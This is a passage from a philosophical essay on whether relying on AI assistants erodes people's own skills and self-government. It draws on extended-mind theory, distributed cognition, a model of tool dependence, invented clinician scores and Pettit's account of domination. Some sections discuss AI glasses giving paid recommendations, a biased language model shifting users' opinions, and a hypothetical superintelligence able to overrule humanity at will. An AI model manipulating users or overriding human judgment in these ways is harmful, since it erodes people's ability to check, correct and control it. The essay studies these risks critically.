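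That may be good psychology, but it does little to reassure someone worried about being deceived. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, offers a better reply. Parsell agrees that people need guards against deception but denies that these must take up attention. If the brain is a network in which all stored information bears on every process, then suspicion of cheats will operate whenever it is relevant, without taking up any extra attention. Features of the tool can also provide some protection. Otto would recognise an entry in somebody else's handwriting, and a password keeps strangers out of a phone. When the external resource is another person, Parsell suggests relying on established trust. Constantly checking on a partner damages the relationship that makes it safe to rely on them, and in a good relationship deceit may be less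 likely than misremembering.

Parsell's guards suit a diary better than an AI assistant. Handwriting and passwords protect the owner's entries from tampering by outsiders. But the developer did not write what her assistant produces, and the company that trained it can change how it behaves without a password. She could come to trust the company, as people trust a bank, but its interests will not always match hers. Automated tests are one external guard that does work well for her. They run a program on examples and report any failures, so she can catch many faults without reading every line. But someone has to decide what the tests should check, and if the assistant writes the tests too, she is back to trusting it.

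In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett thinks hostility is a worse problem for extended minds than even Sterelny allowed. A young cuckoo gets a reed warbler to feed it by making begging calls that may sound like a whole nest of chicks. When researchers played recordings of these calls, warblers brought more food regardless of what was in the nest. The cuckoo can manipulate the warbler only through the warbler's eyes and ears. But Spurrett argues that if part of an animal's or a person's thinking happens outside the body, others can interfere with that part directly. For example, someone who could alter Otto's notebook unnoticed would not have to persuade him of anything.

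### AI extenders

Margondai and colleagues respond to the dilemma by adopting a looser idea of what extends a mind, taken from Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019). *AI Extenders* defines a cognitive extender as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that is coupled to the person to enable or improve their thinking. The definition also requires that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when the extender is absent. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. The definition doesn't require automatic endorsement, so a person can check and correct an extender without disqualifying it.

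Their example is translation. Someone who feeds a whole novel into a translation program and accepts the output has outsourced the job. Another translator works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy passages, translating those she expects it to get wrong, and correcting sentences that make no sense. For her, the program is an extender, and if she knows a little of both languages, she and the program together will translate much better than either could alone.

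This avoids the dilemma by making control matter instead of trust. But Hernández-Orallo and Vold regard the tool's lack of autonomy as crucial, and a highly capable assistant may be too autonomous to qualify. When a developer describes a program and the assistant writes most of it, that is rather like handing over the novel. Margondai and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The longer an assistant can work without its user, the less it resembles an extender, so the relocation reply may get harder to defend as AI improves.

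The words "or more than" in the definition cover cases where removing an extender takes away more than it added. Suppose the developer could finish ten features a month before she had the assistant and can finish fifteen with it. After a year, she works without it for a month and finishes seven. The assistant added five features a month, but removing it reduces her output by eight. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this kind of extra loss atrophy, and they stress that the danger arises when the extender is withdrawn or suddenly fails.

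They also warn about manipulation, because an AI extender may need a detailed model of its user to help effectively, and a company could use that model to watch and steer the person. They recommend that developers build extenders that people can remove without being disabled, and that regulators who certify an extender pay most attention to what happens when it changes or stops working. So the account that best allows a supervised AI to be part of someone's mind also treats the decline of unaided skill as a real harm. A defender of the relocation reply who adopts this account can no longer say that nothing has been lost.

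### Can an AI system itself be extended?

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model can itself be an extended system, which is a different question from whether its user's mind is extended. They connected one of OpenAI's GPT models to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. When someone types a question, an app searches the database for relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. Given short passages, the model could report that Clark had owned a cat called Lolo, which it could not do alone.

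Smart and colleagues cautiously conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, even though the database seems to do for the model what the notebook does for Otto. Their main reason is that Otto chooses to open his notebook, whereas the model just receives what the app has found. One could equally well describe the model as an extension of the app. A footnote explains that the three authors disagree about how much this problem matters and that the paper gives the lead author's view. They also note that in newer systems the model can start the search itself, which may remove the problem.

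None of this shows whether a person who uses ChatGPT has an extended mind. But the reasoning does suggest asking who starts the process and who gets consulted in the developer's case. At present she makes the requests, as Otto does. If the assistant began planning the work and occasionally asked for her opinion, her position would be closer to the notebook's.

### AI that helps to form intentions

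So far the developer has known what she wanted and the assistant has helped her to get it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, building on a 2024 article by Barandiaran and Almendros, use "midtended" for cases in which generative AI also helps to shape what a person means to do. Their first example involves no AI. A conference speaker says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, then starts to criticize his writing but can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse". The speaker accepts it and carries on, feeling that this was what he meant all along.

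They define midtended cognition as cognition in which a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author. Most chatbot use does not count, because asking for a complete email or picture and getting it back is closer to conversation. Midtended cognition happens on a smaller scale, as when words appear while someone is still writing the sentence. By this test, the developer's cognition may be midtended when she accepts a suggested half-line of code as she types, but she is conversing when she describes a program and receives it.

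Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that standard theories of extended cognition do not fit such cases, because those theories assume that only the person generates anything with a purpose. Otto's notebook, for example, does not suggest a museum for him to visit. They think theories of social thinking do not fit either, because the AI is not an autonomous agent with its own point of view.

Small suggestions are also easy to endorse. The developer may accept one because it is roughly what she was about to write, because it looks familiar, because she is tired, or because she suspects that the assistant's standards are higher than hers. In an earlier paper, Pérez-Verdugo described a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. The player may feel completely absorbed, as if the racket were part of her arm, even though it is changing her strokes in ways she isn't fully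 aware of. A user's feeling that a tool has become part of her is therefore weak evidence that it is doing what she intended.

Advertisers could take advantage of this. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner wearing AI glasses who has ordered fish on a hot day and is hesitating over the wine. A voice in her ear recommends a white wine whose producer has paid for the recommendation. The wine suits the food, the weather and her tastes. She might well have chosen it herself if she had noticed it on the list, but she might equally have chosen either of two others.

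Sterelny's advice to be vigilant is hard to follow here. If the diner checks the suggestion against what she wants, it will pass, because she had no settled preference until she heard it. Tuning the glasses more closely to her tastes would make them seem even more a part of her, but the company does the tuning, and she can't easily tell what else it has tuned them for. Otto's twin, whose notebook gave the wrong address, would at least discover the error when he found no museum on 51st Street. The diner would probably enjoy her wine and never learn that someone had paid for the suggestion.

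## Does the competence belong to the person or to the system?

A defender of the relocation reply can avoid the dispute over which tools are part of a person's mind by crediting the skill to the developer and her assistant as a hybrid system, like Hutchins's navigation team. The two plainly produce programs together, whether or not the assistant is part of her mind. The claim that the system has the skill is therefore easier to accept than the claim about her mind, but it tells us less about what she can do herself.

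### Two views of a tool

In a 1991 chapter, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished two views of a cognitive artifact, a device that stores, displays or operates on information. In the system view, an outside observer sees the person and the artifact together do the same task better than the person did alone, so the artifact seems to amplify the person's ability. In the personal view, which is the user's own, the artifact has changed the task but not the person's ability.

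Norman's *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of a later book, uses a game to illustrate how much a task can change. Two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, using each digit only once, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Playing this well takes a lot of mental arithmetic. If a player writes the digits in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom, every winning set of three lies in a straight line, and the game becomes noughts and crosses. She has stopped doing arithmetic, but an observer who saw only which digits she chose might think she had got better at it.

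The person view and the system view are both accurate. The developer's employer, who sees programs arriving faster, takes the system view. That view does not imply that she has become better at what she used to do.

The player with the square still chooses every move. Hutchins notes in *Cognitive Artifacts* that computers can mimic some human thinking as well as reorganise what their users do. An AI could tell the player which digit to choose. She would then play perfectly, but her task would be to repeat what she was told.

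Pea (1993) argues that intelligence is distributed over people and their tools. He describes a forest ranger who needs the diameters of trees to estimate how much timber they contain. With an ordinary tape, she measures 6 feet around a trunk, remembers that the circumference divided by the diameter is about 22/7, and works out a diameter of 1.9 feet. Then someone invents a tape with a scale marked in diameters, and the ranger wraps it around the trunk and reads off 1.9 feet.

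Pea thinks the ranger with the new tape doesn't represent the problem, plan a solution or check it, because the tape's designers have done most of that for her. He offers this as an argument for distributed intelligence, and he complains that schools make people look "dumb" by denying them such resources. But a critic of deskilling could use the same description to show what the ranger no longer does herself.

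According to Pea, the only errors still possible are misreading the new tape and using it for something else, such as measuring a plank. He overlooks the possibility that the tape is misprinted. A ranger who knows the formula can test the new tape against an ordinary one, but a ranger who has learned only to read off diameters cannot. In *Design principles for cognitive artifacts*, Norman (1992) requires devices to support both execution and evaluation, roughly doing something and judging how it turned out. The new tape helps a ranger measure but not check the measurement.

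### Effects with a tool and effects of it

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguish effects *with* a technology, which are changes in performance that occur only while someone is using it, from effects *of* the technology, which are more general and last longer. The developer's faster work on weekdays is an effect with her assistant, and her slower work on the weekend is an effect of it. Effects of a tool can also be good. For example, she might learn a technique by reading the assistant's code and later use it on her own.

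The three authors hoped that technology, used mindfully, would improve both what people can do while using it and what they can do later without it. They also proposed looking for ability in the joint system, because "the system, not the individual alone, carries out the intellectual task" (quoted in the blog post *What if we're not as smart as we think we are?*, 2010). The relocation reply is similar, but it relies entirely on the first kind of effect, what people can do with AI. Deskilling is a harmful effect of the second kind, so evidence that people perform well with AI isn't evidence against deskilling, or vice versa.

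Two years later, Gavriel Salomon warned against carrying the idea too far. In an extract on New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, he accepts that a diagnosis a physician makes with an expert system (a program that applies specialist knowledge) can't be credited to either alone. But he calls a theory that leaves out the individual "truncated and conceptually unsatisfactory". Each partner can grow through the partnership and bring more to the next one. He also thinks that students who will face new situations need both the ability to offload work and some competencies that depend less on their partners.

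If a person can bring more to each partnership, she can presumably also bring less. Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models both possibilities. A complementary tool leaves its user with competence that she keeps when she no longer has the tool. A competitive tool makes its user increasingly dependent on it, and she becomes less competent without it.

The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence, *c*, is how well the user would perform without the tool. Reliance, *x*, is the share of steps she hands to it. Competence changes at the rate

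*r*(1 − *x*)(*m* − *c*) − *μxc*,

where *m* is the highest competence she can reach, and *r* and *μ* set the speed of learning and forgetting. She learns from the steps she does herself and forgets through those she hands over. Reliance, in turn, grows when the tool is available and her competence has fallen below a threshold. Less skill therefore leads to more reliance, which leads to less skill.

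With Krakauer's chosen parameters, this loop has two stable outcomes when the tool's availability is between about 0.38 and 0.87 of its maximum. In that range, two people can have the same access to the same tool, yet the one who learned the task before getting it stays skilled while the other becomes dependent. Above 0.87, even the skilled person loses her competence, and she regains it only if the tool's availability is cut to below 0.38. At 0.95, performance without the tool collapses, but performance with it stays high, so observing only the person and tool together would not reveal the loss.

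These thresholds come from the model's parameters, not from measurements of people, and Krakauer rates the existing evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. He also makes a doubtful assumption, that the ceiling *m* is set by the tool's transparency, the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct in her mind. A map is transparent in this sense, unlike satellite navigation. In the model, therefore, a taxi driver can't start out knowing more about her city than her satnav reveals, although she could have learned the streets by driving them for years.

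Krakauer places language models on both sides of his distinction. A user who reconstructs and verifies a model's output can learn a method from it, but a user who just accepts the output does not. When the output is correct, the two users produce the same work.

### Person-solo and person-plus

Perkins (1993) developed the system view furthest. *Person-plus* starts with a student who has made careful, well-organised notes on medieval history. Most theories of learning would count only what is in her head as learned. Perkins calls the student without her resources the person-solo, and the student together with her notebook and other surroundings the person-plus. The person-plus has also learned what is in the notebook. For an engineer designing a bridge, the "plus" includes tables of material strengths, drawings, design software and the rest of the team.

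He then proposes the equivalent access hypothesis. How well a person-plus thinks and learns depends on the "access characteristics" of its knowledge: what knowledge there is, what form it takes, how easily the person can retrieve it, and what she can build from it. Whether the knowledge is inside or outside her head makes no difference in itself. This resembles Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, but Perkins is proposing a unit for studying thinking and learning, so he doesn't need to say where the mind ends.

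Perkins admits that the hypothesis is brash and quickly limits it. Even the best-indexed notebook does not work exactly like a well-memorised set of facts, and each has advantages over the other, so he wants us to compare how they function. He also counts information in a person's surroundings as learned only on the assumption that it stays accessible. The developer can therefore use the hypothesis to decide what to check, such as whether she can get at the knowledge on a weekend, but not as a general assurance that she has lost nothing.

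Perkins also argues that people don't automatically make good use of the support available to them. In the studies he cites, students with word processors mostly corrected spelling and made small style changes, and rarely restructured their drafts. Experienced writers did restructure theirs, as they had already done by hand, so they got more from the same "plus".

### Handing over decisions

Perkins would let tools make decisions as well as do the work, whereas an opponent of the relocation reply might reserve the decisions for the person. He calls the routines that make choices, whether in a person or a machine, executive function, and he thinks that ceding this function to the surroundings is often one of the most powerful things people can do. For example, someone assembling a stereo should follow the instructions if they are clear. People write contracts and laws to fix some decisions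 in advance, because human judgment is capricious when interests conflict. A married couple may agree in writing to discuss money for no more than an hour on Saturday mornings.

Perkins adds that people usually keep "some latitude or power of override", which may belong to an individual or to a group such as a jury. He mentions this almost in passing, as a description of what people normally do, and doesn't argue that they must keep it. Overriding is also easy in his examples. The couple can tear up their agreement, and the person with the stereo can ignore an instruction that obviously won't work.

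Perkins worries more about learners. At first a teacher, textbook or program makes most of the choices, and ideally the student takes them over as she improves, but in much of education she never does. Schools choose nearly all the problems that students work on, so students get no practice in choosing problems and later don't notice ones in everyday life that they could solve. Perkins doesn't think learners always need this control, since a typing drill can work well without it. But a new programmer who has always let an assistant decide how to divide up a job could be in the same position as those students.

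In Krakauer's model, this transfer of control can be lasting. Suppose it is uncertain which goal to pursue, and the tool is at least as good as the person at remembering and carrying out steps and better at choosing among them. The quickest way to finish is then to let the tool set the goal, which makes the person its instrument. If the tool's model of the task is too large for her to learn, she cannot easily go back to setting the goal herself. This assumes there is a right goal to discover. It therefore fits a clinician who doesn't yet know which disease to treat, but it fits the diner with the AI glasses less well, because the diner had no settled preference for the glasses to find.

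### What should stay in the person's head?

Perkins does make one large exception to equivalent access. Higher-order knowledge, as he uses the term, covers a field's strategies for solving problems and its ways of justifying, explaining and inquiring. For a programmer, it might include how to track down a fault and what would count as good evidence that a program works. Perkins thinks that this knowledge should mostly be in the person, or spread among the people taking part, and he concedes that this is contrary to "the general spirit of distributed cognition". He gives four reasons:

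- People doing complex work draw on it almost continuously, unlike a formula they look up once a month.
- It changes little, so it may as well be in long-term memory.
- It takes up little room compared with a field's facts and procedures.
- People need it in many places, including at meetings and while mowing the lawn.

An AI assistant on a phone weakens some of these reasons, because its owner can take it to meetings and consult it all day. Higher-order knowledge is easy to remember because it is stable and compact, but that doesn't mean anyone has to remember it. If an AI supplied this knowledge as readily as memory does, Perkins's own hypothesis would seem to permit handing it over to the AI too.

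But his functional test also suggests a reason he doesn't give. If the developer's program and the standards she judges it by both came from the same tool, one fault could spoil both, as it could when an assistant checks its own code. A textbook or a colleague could supply independent standards, though, so she need not carry them all in her own head.

Perkins ends by suggesting that a person may be "the sum and the swarm of participations" rather than the solitary core left when we subtract her surroundings. A defender of the relocation reply could welcome this, because the developer's work with her assistant would then be as much a part of her as anything she does alone. But her weekend project, which is going badly, is also one of her participations.

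### An example with invented figures

Suppose a hospital scores a clinician's diagnoses from 0 to 100. (The figures are invented.) She averages 70 on her own and 90 with an AI system. After several years with the AI, she averages only 55 on her own. The effect with the AI is the 20 points she gained when using it, and the effect of the AI is the 15 points she lost when working alone.

If the AI is available for a share *p* of her cases, and she knows when it is not, her overall average is

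90*p* + 55(1 − *p*) = 55 + 35*p*.

This is higher than 70 whenever *p* is more than 15/35, or about 43%. If the AI were down half the time, she would still average 72.5, which is better than if she had never used it. A colleague who had the same AI and kept in practice would average 70 + 20*p*. But with the AI available for 99% of cases, the colleague's lead would be 0.15 points, and the hospital might reasonably ask whether the practice was worth the time.

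Now suppose that the AI is always available but gives a wrong answer that looks right in 5% of cases. A clinician who accepts the wrong answer scores 30 on that case, while one who notices the error works alone.

| Clinician | Score when the AI fails | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the fault and still has an unaided skill of 70 | 70 | 89 |
| Notices the fault but has an unaided skill of 55 | 55 | 88.25 |
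| Does not notice the fault | 30 | 87 |

Each average is 95% of 90 plus 5% of the score when the AI fails. Noticing the fault and being able to do the work alone add 40 points when the AI is wrong, but only 2 points on average. If a hospital reviewed 20 random cases from each clinician, each sample would have a 36% chance of containing no AI failures, and without failures the three clinicians would look equally good. If the AI improved to failing in only 1% of cases, the difference between the best and worst averages would shrink to 0.4 points, although each missed fault would be as bad as before.

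The relocation reply is strong here if only the average matters. Even the clinician who never notices a fault scores 17 points higher than she would have without AI, which is a large gain for her patients. If the time she spent staying in practice lowered her results elsewhere by more than 2 points, letting the skill go would produce the better average. Whether anything besides such results should matter is a separate question.

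An average also hides how the failures are distributed. The same 5% could come from a bad software update that made every answer wrong for about 18 days a year. During that time, the clinician who didn't notice would score 30 on every patient, far below the 70 she once managed alone. The example assumes that some clinicians would miss the faults, and it is not evidence of how many would or how much skill people lose by using AI.

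### What a competent system implies about its human member

Calling the clinician and her AI a competent system means that they get good results together under certain conditions. If those conditions are ordinary working days, she must do her present job well enough for the pair to succeed, perhaps by entering the symptoms accurately and explaining the diagnosis kindly. But she may not be able to make the diagnosis herself, recognise a bad one, or carry on with a different AI. The hospital can't infer any of these abilities from an average of 87 or even 89, because luck with the cases could easily account for 2 points.

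The claim implies more if the conditions include failures of the AI. A pair that still scores 70 when the AI is wrong must have some way of catching the error, unless the score is luck. But a pharmacist or a separate checking program might catch it instead of the clinician. To find out what she can do herself, the hospital would have to give her answers it knew to be wrong, without the pharmacist or the program to help, and see whether she rejected them and what she did next.

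## What does self-government need besides good results?

The clinician's average score shows how well her patients do, but not whether she is in charge of her own work. Suppose the AI improved until it almost never failed, so that the averages gave the hospital no reason to care about her unaided skill. Opponents of the relocation reply would say that she could still be missing something. Their argument runs:

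1. People govern some part of their lives only if what happens there answers to their own judgment.
2. When they act through a tool, what happens answers to their judgment only if they can evaluate, override and replace the tool.
3. If the tool itself supplies those abilities, only its continued good conduct secures them.
4. Something that depends wholly on the thing it checks is not an independent check.
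5. Handing a skill to AI can improve results while leaving people with no independent check on the AI.
6. Therefore, the competence of a hybrid system can rise while the self-government of its human member falls.

Results depend on a person's judgment if they would change when she judged that they should. The temperature of a room depends on the tenant's judgment if she can adjust the thermostat, even on days when she leaves it alone. If the landlord sets the temperature from another building, the room may be just as warm, but its temperature no longer depends on her judgment.

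The conclusion is only that people who hand over a skill can end up with no independent check. How often they do is an empirical question.

### Evaluate, override, replace

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioid painkillers might be addicted to them. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who uses it could need all three abilities:

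- To evaluate a tool is to tell whether it is doing well. The doctor evaluates NarxCare when she asks a patient about his high score and learns that most of the pills were for his dog.
- To override a tool is to stop or overrule it in a given case. She overrides NarxCare if she prescribes the painkillers anyway.
- To replace a tool is to go on without it or with another. She can replace NarxCare if she knows how to assess addiction by interviewing patients, or if her clinic can switch to a different system.

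A person can have one of these abilities without the others. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises get labelled as overprescribers and may lose their licences or face prosecution. Such a doctor may know that a score is wrong and still not dare to overrule it. Another doctor might have the authority to overrule scores but not know which ones are wrong, so she could only overrule them at random. And a doctor who can't assess patients without the score must choose between a score she distrusts and no assessment.

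None of the three abilities requires a person to do everything the tool does. Radiologists can't produce an image of someone's insides by hand, but they learn how an MRI scan can go wrong. For example, they notice when a patient isn't holding their breath and pause the scan. The counterargument therefore only supports preserving the skills that people turn out to need for evaluating, overriding and replacing AI.

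### Freedom and the well-treated ward

One could object from the start that if the results are good, it doesn't matter whose judgment they depend on. Political philosophers have long thought about this, because some people live well only as long as someone else allows it.

According to a review in Prospect, the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices, but he has enormous power over her. Pettit thinks this power makes her unfree, even though she would be free if freedom meant being left alone.

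Pettit calls his view republican, after the Roman republic. The Romans considered a slave unfree even if the master was kind. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adapts Isaiah Berlin's comparison of a free choice to a set of open doors. Suppose all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked. People who walk through do so only because he lets them. Pettit concludes that freedom requires both that the doors are open and that no one can shut them at will.

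The doorkeeper's power over them is what Pettit (2026) calls domination in *Domination and Subordination*. On his definition, someone dominates a person's choice to the extent that they can interfere in it more or less at will, by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do one of these things. An employer who could fire staff for their political opinions dominates their choice to speak, even if he lets them say what they like.

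Following rules doesn't remove the problem. Pettit writes that interference that conforms to rules "may nevertheless remain uncontrolled by you" (quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 145*). An AI could apply the same rules to everybody, without error or favouritism, and still leave people with no control over those rules.

The company behind the developer's assistant can raise the price, withdraw the service or change what it recommends. It could do the same a year ago, but that gave it little power over her because she could still easily write programs herself. Losing that skill removed part of her protection, even if the company never takes advantage of the change.

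Pettit does not count the loss of a skill as domination, however, because only another agent can dominate someone, and that agent must know that it has the power. A satnav does not dominate a driver who can't read a map. Lazar (2024) begins an essay on automated power with John Dewey's remark that an instrument can become a master, "not because it has a will but because man has not". On Pettit's account, this would be a loss of capacity. Pettit thinks people must be able to take an option before we can ask whether they are free to take it. He adds that weaknesses such as illness and poverty can expose people to domination by others, and deskilling could plausibly do the same.

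Pettit also cares most about what he calls the basic liberties, choices people need to live well in their society. The developer's weekend project is hardly one of these. He would have more reason to worry about her if she could work only for firms that supplied one particular assistant, because being able to change jobs is a basic liberty.

Some writers think domination through AI already exists. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation, makes a similar case about sectors such as healthcare, where a system's developers may dominate people who use it only indirectly. A patient whose doctor relies on NarxCare would be an example.

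Kolodny, a critic whom Pettit answers, thinks the more basic wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. In his view, only human beings can be subordinate to one another, and he considers it a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. The developer is therefore not subordinate to her assistant or to the company on this view, though Kolodny grants that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable. This means the counterargument relies on a view closer to Pettit's than to Kolodny's.

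### Would a friendly master be so bad?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to an imagined benevolent superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Even if the machine asked people what they wanted and then did it, that would not be enough, since it could stop doing so. Citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

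Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same reasoning would show that people should not want God to exist, since an all-powerful God could also interfere at will and nobody could remove him. Luck then imagines that humanity, made decadent by AI's gifts, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. He argues that a friendly AI that could prevent this would be better than one that could not. He concludes that we should want only as much freedom as still allows someone to interfere for the right reasons.

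Luck accepts that a friendly AI would reduce human freedom but disputes how much the loss matters. His examples mostly concern people who are about to harm others, such as the alien-hunters, a terrorist group and an abusive parent. Few defenders of self-government think it includes a right to do that. Luck mentions that parents may rightly dominate their children, but he declines to argue that adults are like children. His examples therefore give little reason to accept a master in one's own affairs. He also assumes that the master has the right motives, but people deciding whether to trust it would need some way to tell whether it did.

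### Autonomy and competence

Freedom from domination can't be the whole basis of the counterargument, because an AI that nobody uses to control anyone can still make mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues supply another basis. They understand autonomy as self-governance and divide its conditions into competence conditions, which concern abilities such as memory, planning and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that the values people act on are their own.

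They apply these conditions to particular domains, such as diagnosing patients or managing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of addicted smokers, who may run their lives well in general but be unable to control their smoking. Similarly, the developer could lose autonomy as a programmer but keep it as a parent or a voter.

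Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI threatens competence in a domain because it rarely shows signs of failing, unlike a broken shovel or an aeroplane with warning lights. People then can't tell whether their decisions are promoting what they care about. Over the years, deskilling may also make them less confident about rejecting the AI's suggestions.

Authenticity matters because people evaluate a tool by their own standards, and the tool may have influenced those standards. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased one way or the other. The writers tended to adopt the model's slant, both in their posts and when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when they already agreed with it, and 30% did when they disagreed. This suggests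 that an AI can shape the views people would check it against, as the AI glasses did for the diner choosing her wine, although the experiment did not test people's deepest values or follow them for years.

*Autonomy by Design* comes close to accepting the relocation reply for programming. It says that it may not matter that a programmer loses some of her ability to write code if she and the assistant now write better code together. Yet it later says that learning to code will stay relevant, because it gives people the insight they need to judge whether a program works and find out why it doesn't. These statements are compatible if the loss is harmless only while she keeps enough of that insight. Calculators fit the same pattern. They have weakened people's mental arithmetic with little harm, but they are far more reliable than AI, and their serious failures are easier to spot.

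Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people work of their own instead of having them correct an AI's work. In one breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, and either could send the patient for more tests. This approach found more cancers, saved labour and kept the radiologist in practice. In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), the same three authors argue that the design of the AI's role is still crucial even when the system reports how uncertain it is. When a person and an AI must share a task, *Autonomy by Design* suggests having people regularly do it without the AI.

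*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) would have organisations measure how well staff perform unaided, and treat the result as a sign of readiness alongside the state of their equipment. It complains that rules such as the EU's AI Act require a human overseer without specifying how competent that person must be. (The Act does tell organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but it leaves open what that competence is.)

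### Doctors and governments

Most patients couldn't check a diagnosis, and few voters could run a finance ministry. They rely on doctors and officials, yet we don't usually say they have stopped governing themselves. If patients can govern themselves without knowing medicine, it would be odd if developers could no longer do so because they had forgotten how to program.

However, the patient can do more than this objection suggests. He knows whether he is still in pain, and he can refuse an operation or leave his doctor for good. He can also ask a second doctor, whose opinion is useful because it is independent of the first doctor's.

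Pettit describes three similar ways for citizens to control a government. They use the rule of law and the separation of powers to limit what officials can do, they challenge decisions through the courts, the media and street protests, and they choose who holds office. He accepts that appointed experts may set interest rates or compile statistics, so long as they work openly and have to account for what they do. A voter who can't calculate the inflation rate can learn it from a statistics office that the finance minister doesn't control.

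The objection succeeds against the claim that each person must be able to evaluate, override and replace a tool alone. The counterargument should instead be that people must be able to do these things either by themselves or through others who don't depend on the tool. This concedes a lot, because a developer who can no longer judge her assistant's code may still govern her work if a skilled colleague reviews the code for her.

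What the concession does not cover is a world in which the colleague uses the same assistant. Suppose the second doctor and the medical licensing board both consult the AI that produced the first diagnosis. The patient keeps every right he had before, but his second opinion is just the first one again. (Whether a different AI could provide an independent opinion is a separate problem.)

Pettit offers a test for governments that also suits this case. When people dislike a decision, they should have reason to think it was tough luck and not the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. A patient whose dog's painkillers have raised his score could accept the delay as tough luck if someone would listen to his explanation and correct the record. He has much less reason to accept it if every doctor he sees can only read him the score.

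### Parts of the brain

Nobody can inspect their own hippocampus, overrule it or exchange it for another. When people doubt their own judgment, they must use that same judgment to settle the doubt. If self-government required a check independent of everything it checked, no one would ever have governed themselves. A believer in the extended mind can add that an AI that has become part of someone's mind needs no more outside checking than that person's brain does.

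Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that we should model AI as part of the self. They say safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which the person and the AI do different parts of the thinking and constrain each other, and can't come from constraining the AI as though it were separate.

Pettit's theory suggests a reply, because it holds that only another agent's control makes a choice unfree. No company can update a person's hippocampus, and if it fails, she loses a capacity but nobody gains power over her. A company does control the developer's assistant, and would still control it if it counted as part of her mind. Telakivi and colleagues likewise distinguish whether tools are part of someone's thinking from whether she is in control or being manipulated. If a maker could reprogram an implant inside someone's skull, she would still have good reason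 to want a way to check it and switch it off.

This reply addresses power but not honest error. If the assistant ran on the developer's own computer and nobody could alter it, its hidden faults would be much like those of an unreliable memory, which people live with. But people check their memories against diaries, photographs and what their friends recall. Someone whose memory is failing may not realise it if she has nothing to compare it with. We would normally see this as a threat to her self-government, so the brain is not a clear example of a faculty that needs no check.

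The objection does show that the premise about independent checks must not require complete independence, since no check is independent of everything. It is enough if people can compare the AI's work with something the AI did not supply, such as a test result, a colleague's opinion or their own experience of the task.

Gutoreva and colleagues want people to keep setting the goals and making value judgments, and they warn of the danger when AI takes over evaluation and the human role does not adapt. Their view also depends on people keeping some ability to judge the work, because a person who can't tell good work from bad can do little to constrain the AI she works with.

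### Relational autonomy

Another objection is that the counterargument seems to take a person who needs nobody as its ideal, much as the arguments that Cassinadri and Fasoli call ableist treat dependence as a defect. Feminist philosophers have long criticised this ideal of the "self-made man". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many of them, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, now defend relational autonomy. On this view, people become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends, and stay autonomous while depending on others.

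All of this is compatible with the counterargument. Pettit avoids the word "independence" because it suggests self-sufficiency. He prefers "independency", meaning not depending on another's will. Someone could rely on many people and machines and still have independency, provided none of them had unchecked power over her.

Relational theories can also require a person to be able to do quite a lot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diana Meyers thinks that autonomous people exercise skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. Marina Oshana requires actual power over the important matters in one's life. Nora's position is very like that of a serf under a feudal lord's protection, who in Oshana's view has little autonomy, however contented he is, because the lord controls the routine of his life.

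Relational theorists disagree about people who willingly defer to others. Thomas Hill's example is a Deferential Wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves house for his career and hardly forms any wishes of her own. Marilyn Friedman thinks a person can choose subservience autonomously if she has reflected on it and it expresses what she cares about most. Such a person may even decide that other things matter more to her than her future autonomy. If Friedman is right, someone could autonomously hand every decision to an AI. The counterargument should grant this, because it concerns how much of her life the person can direct after she has handed those decisions over.

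Andrea Westlund thinks people are autonomous if they are ready to answer for their commitments when others challenge them, a test that works well for people who use AI. Two people might each take out a loan because an AI recommended it, and their friends might ask why. One explains what she wanted from the loan and considers her friend's criticism. The other types the question into the AI and reads out the reply. Both had the same help, but the second resembles the Deferential Wife, who can answer only with her husband's reasons.

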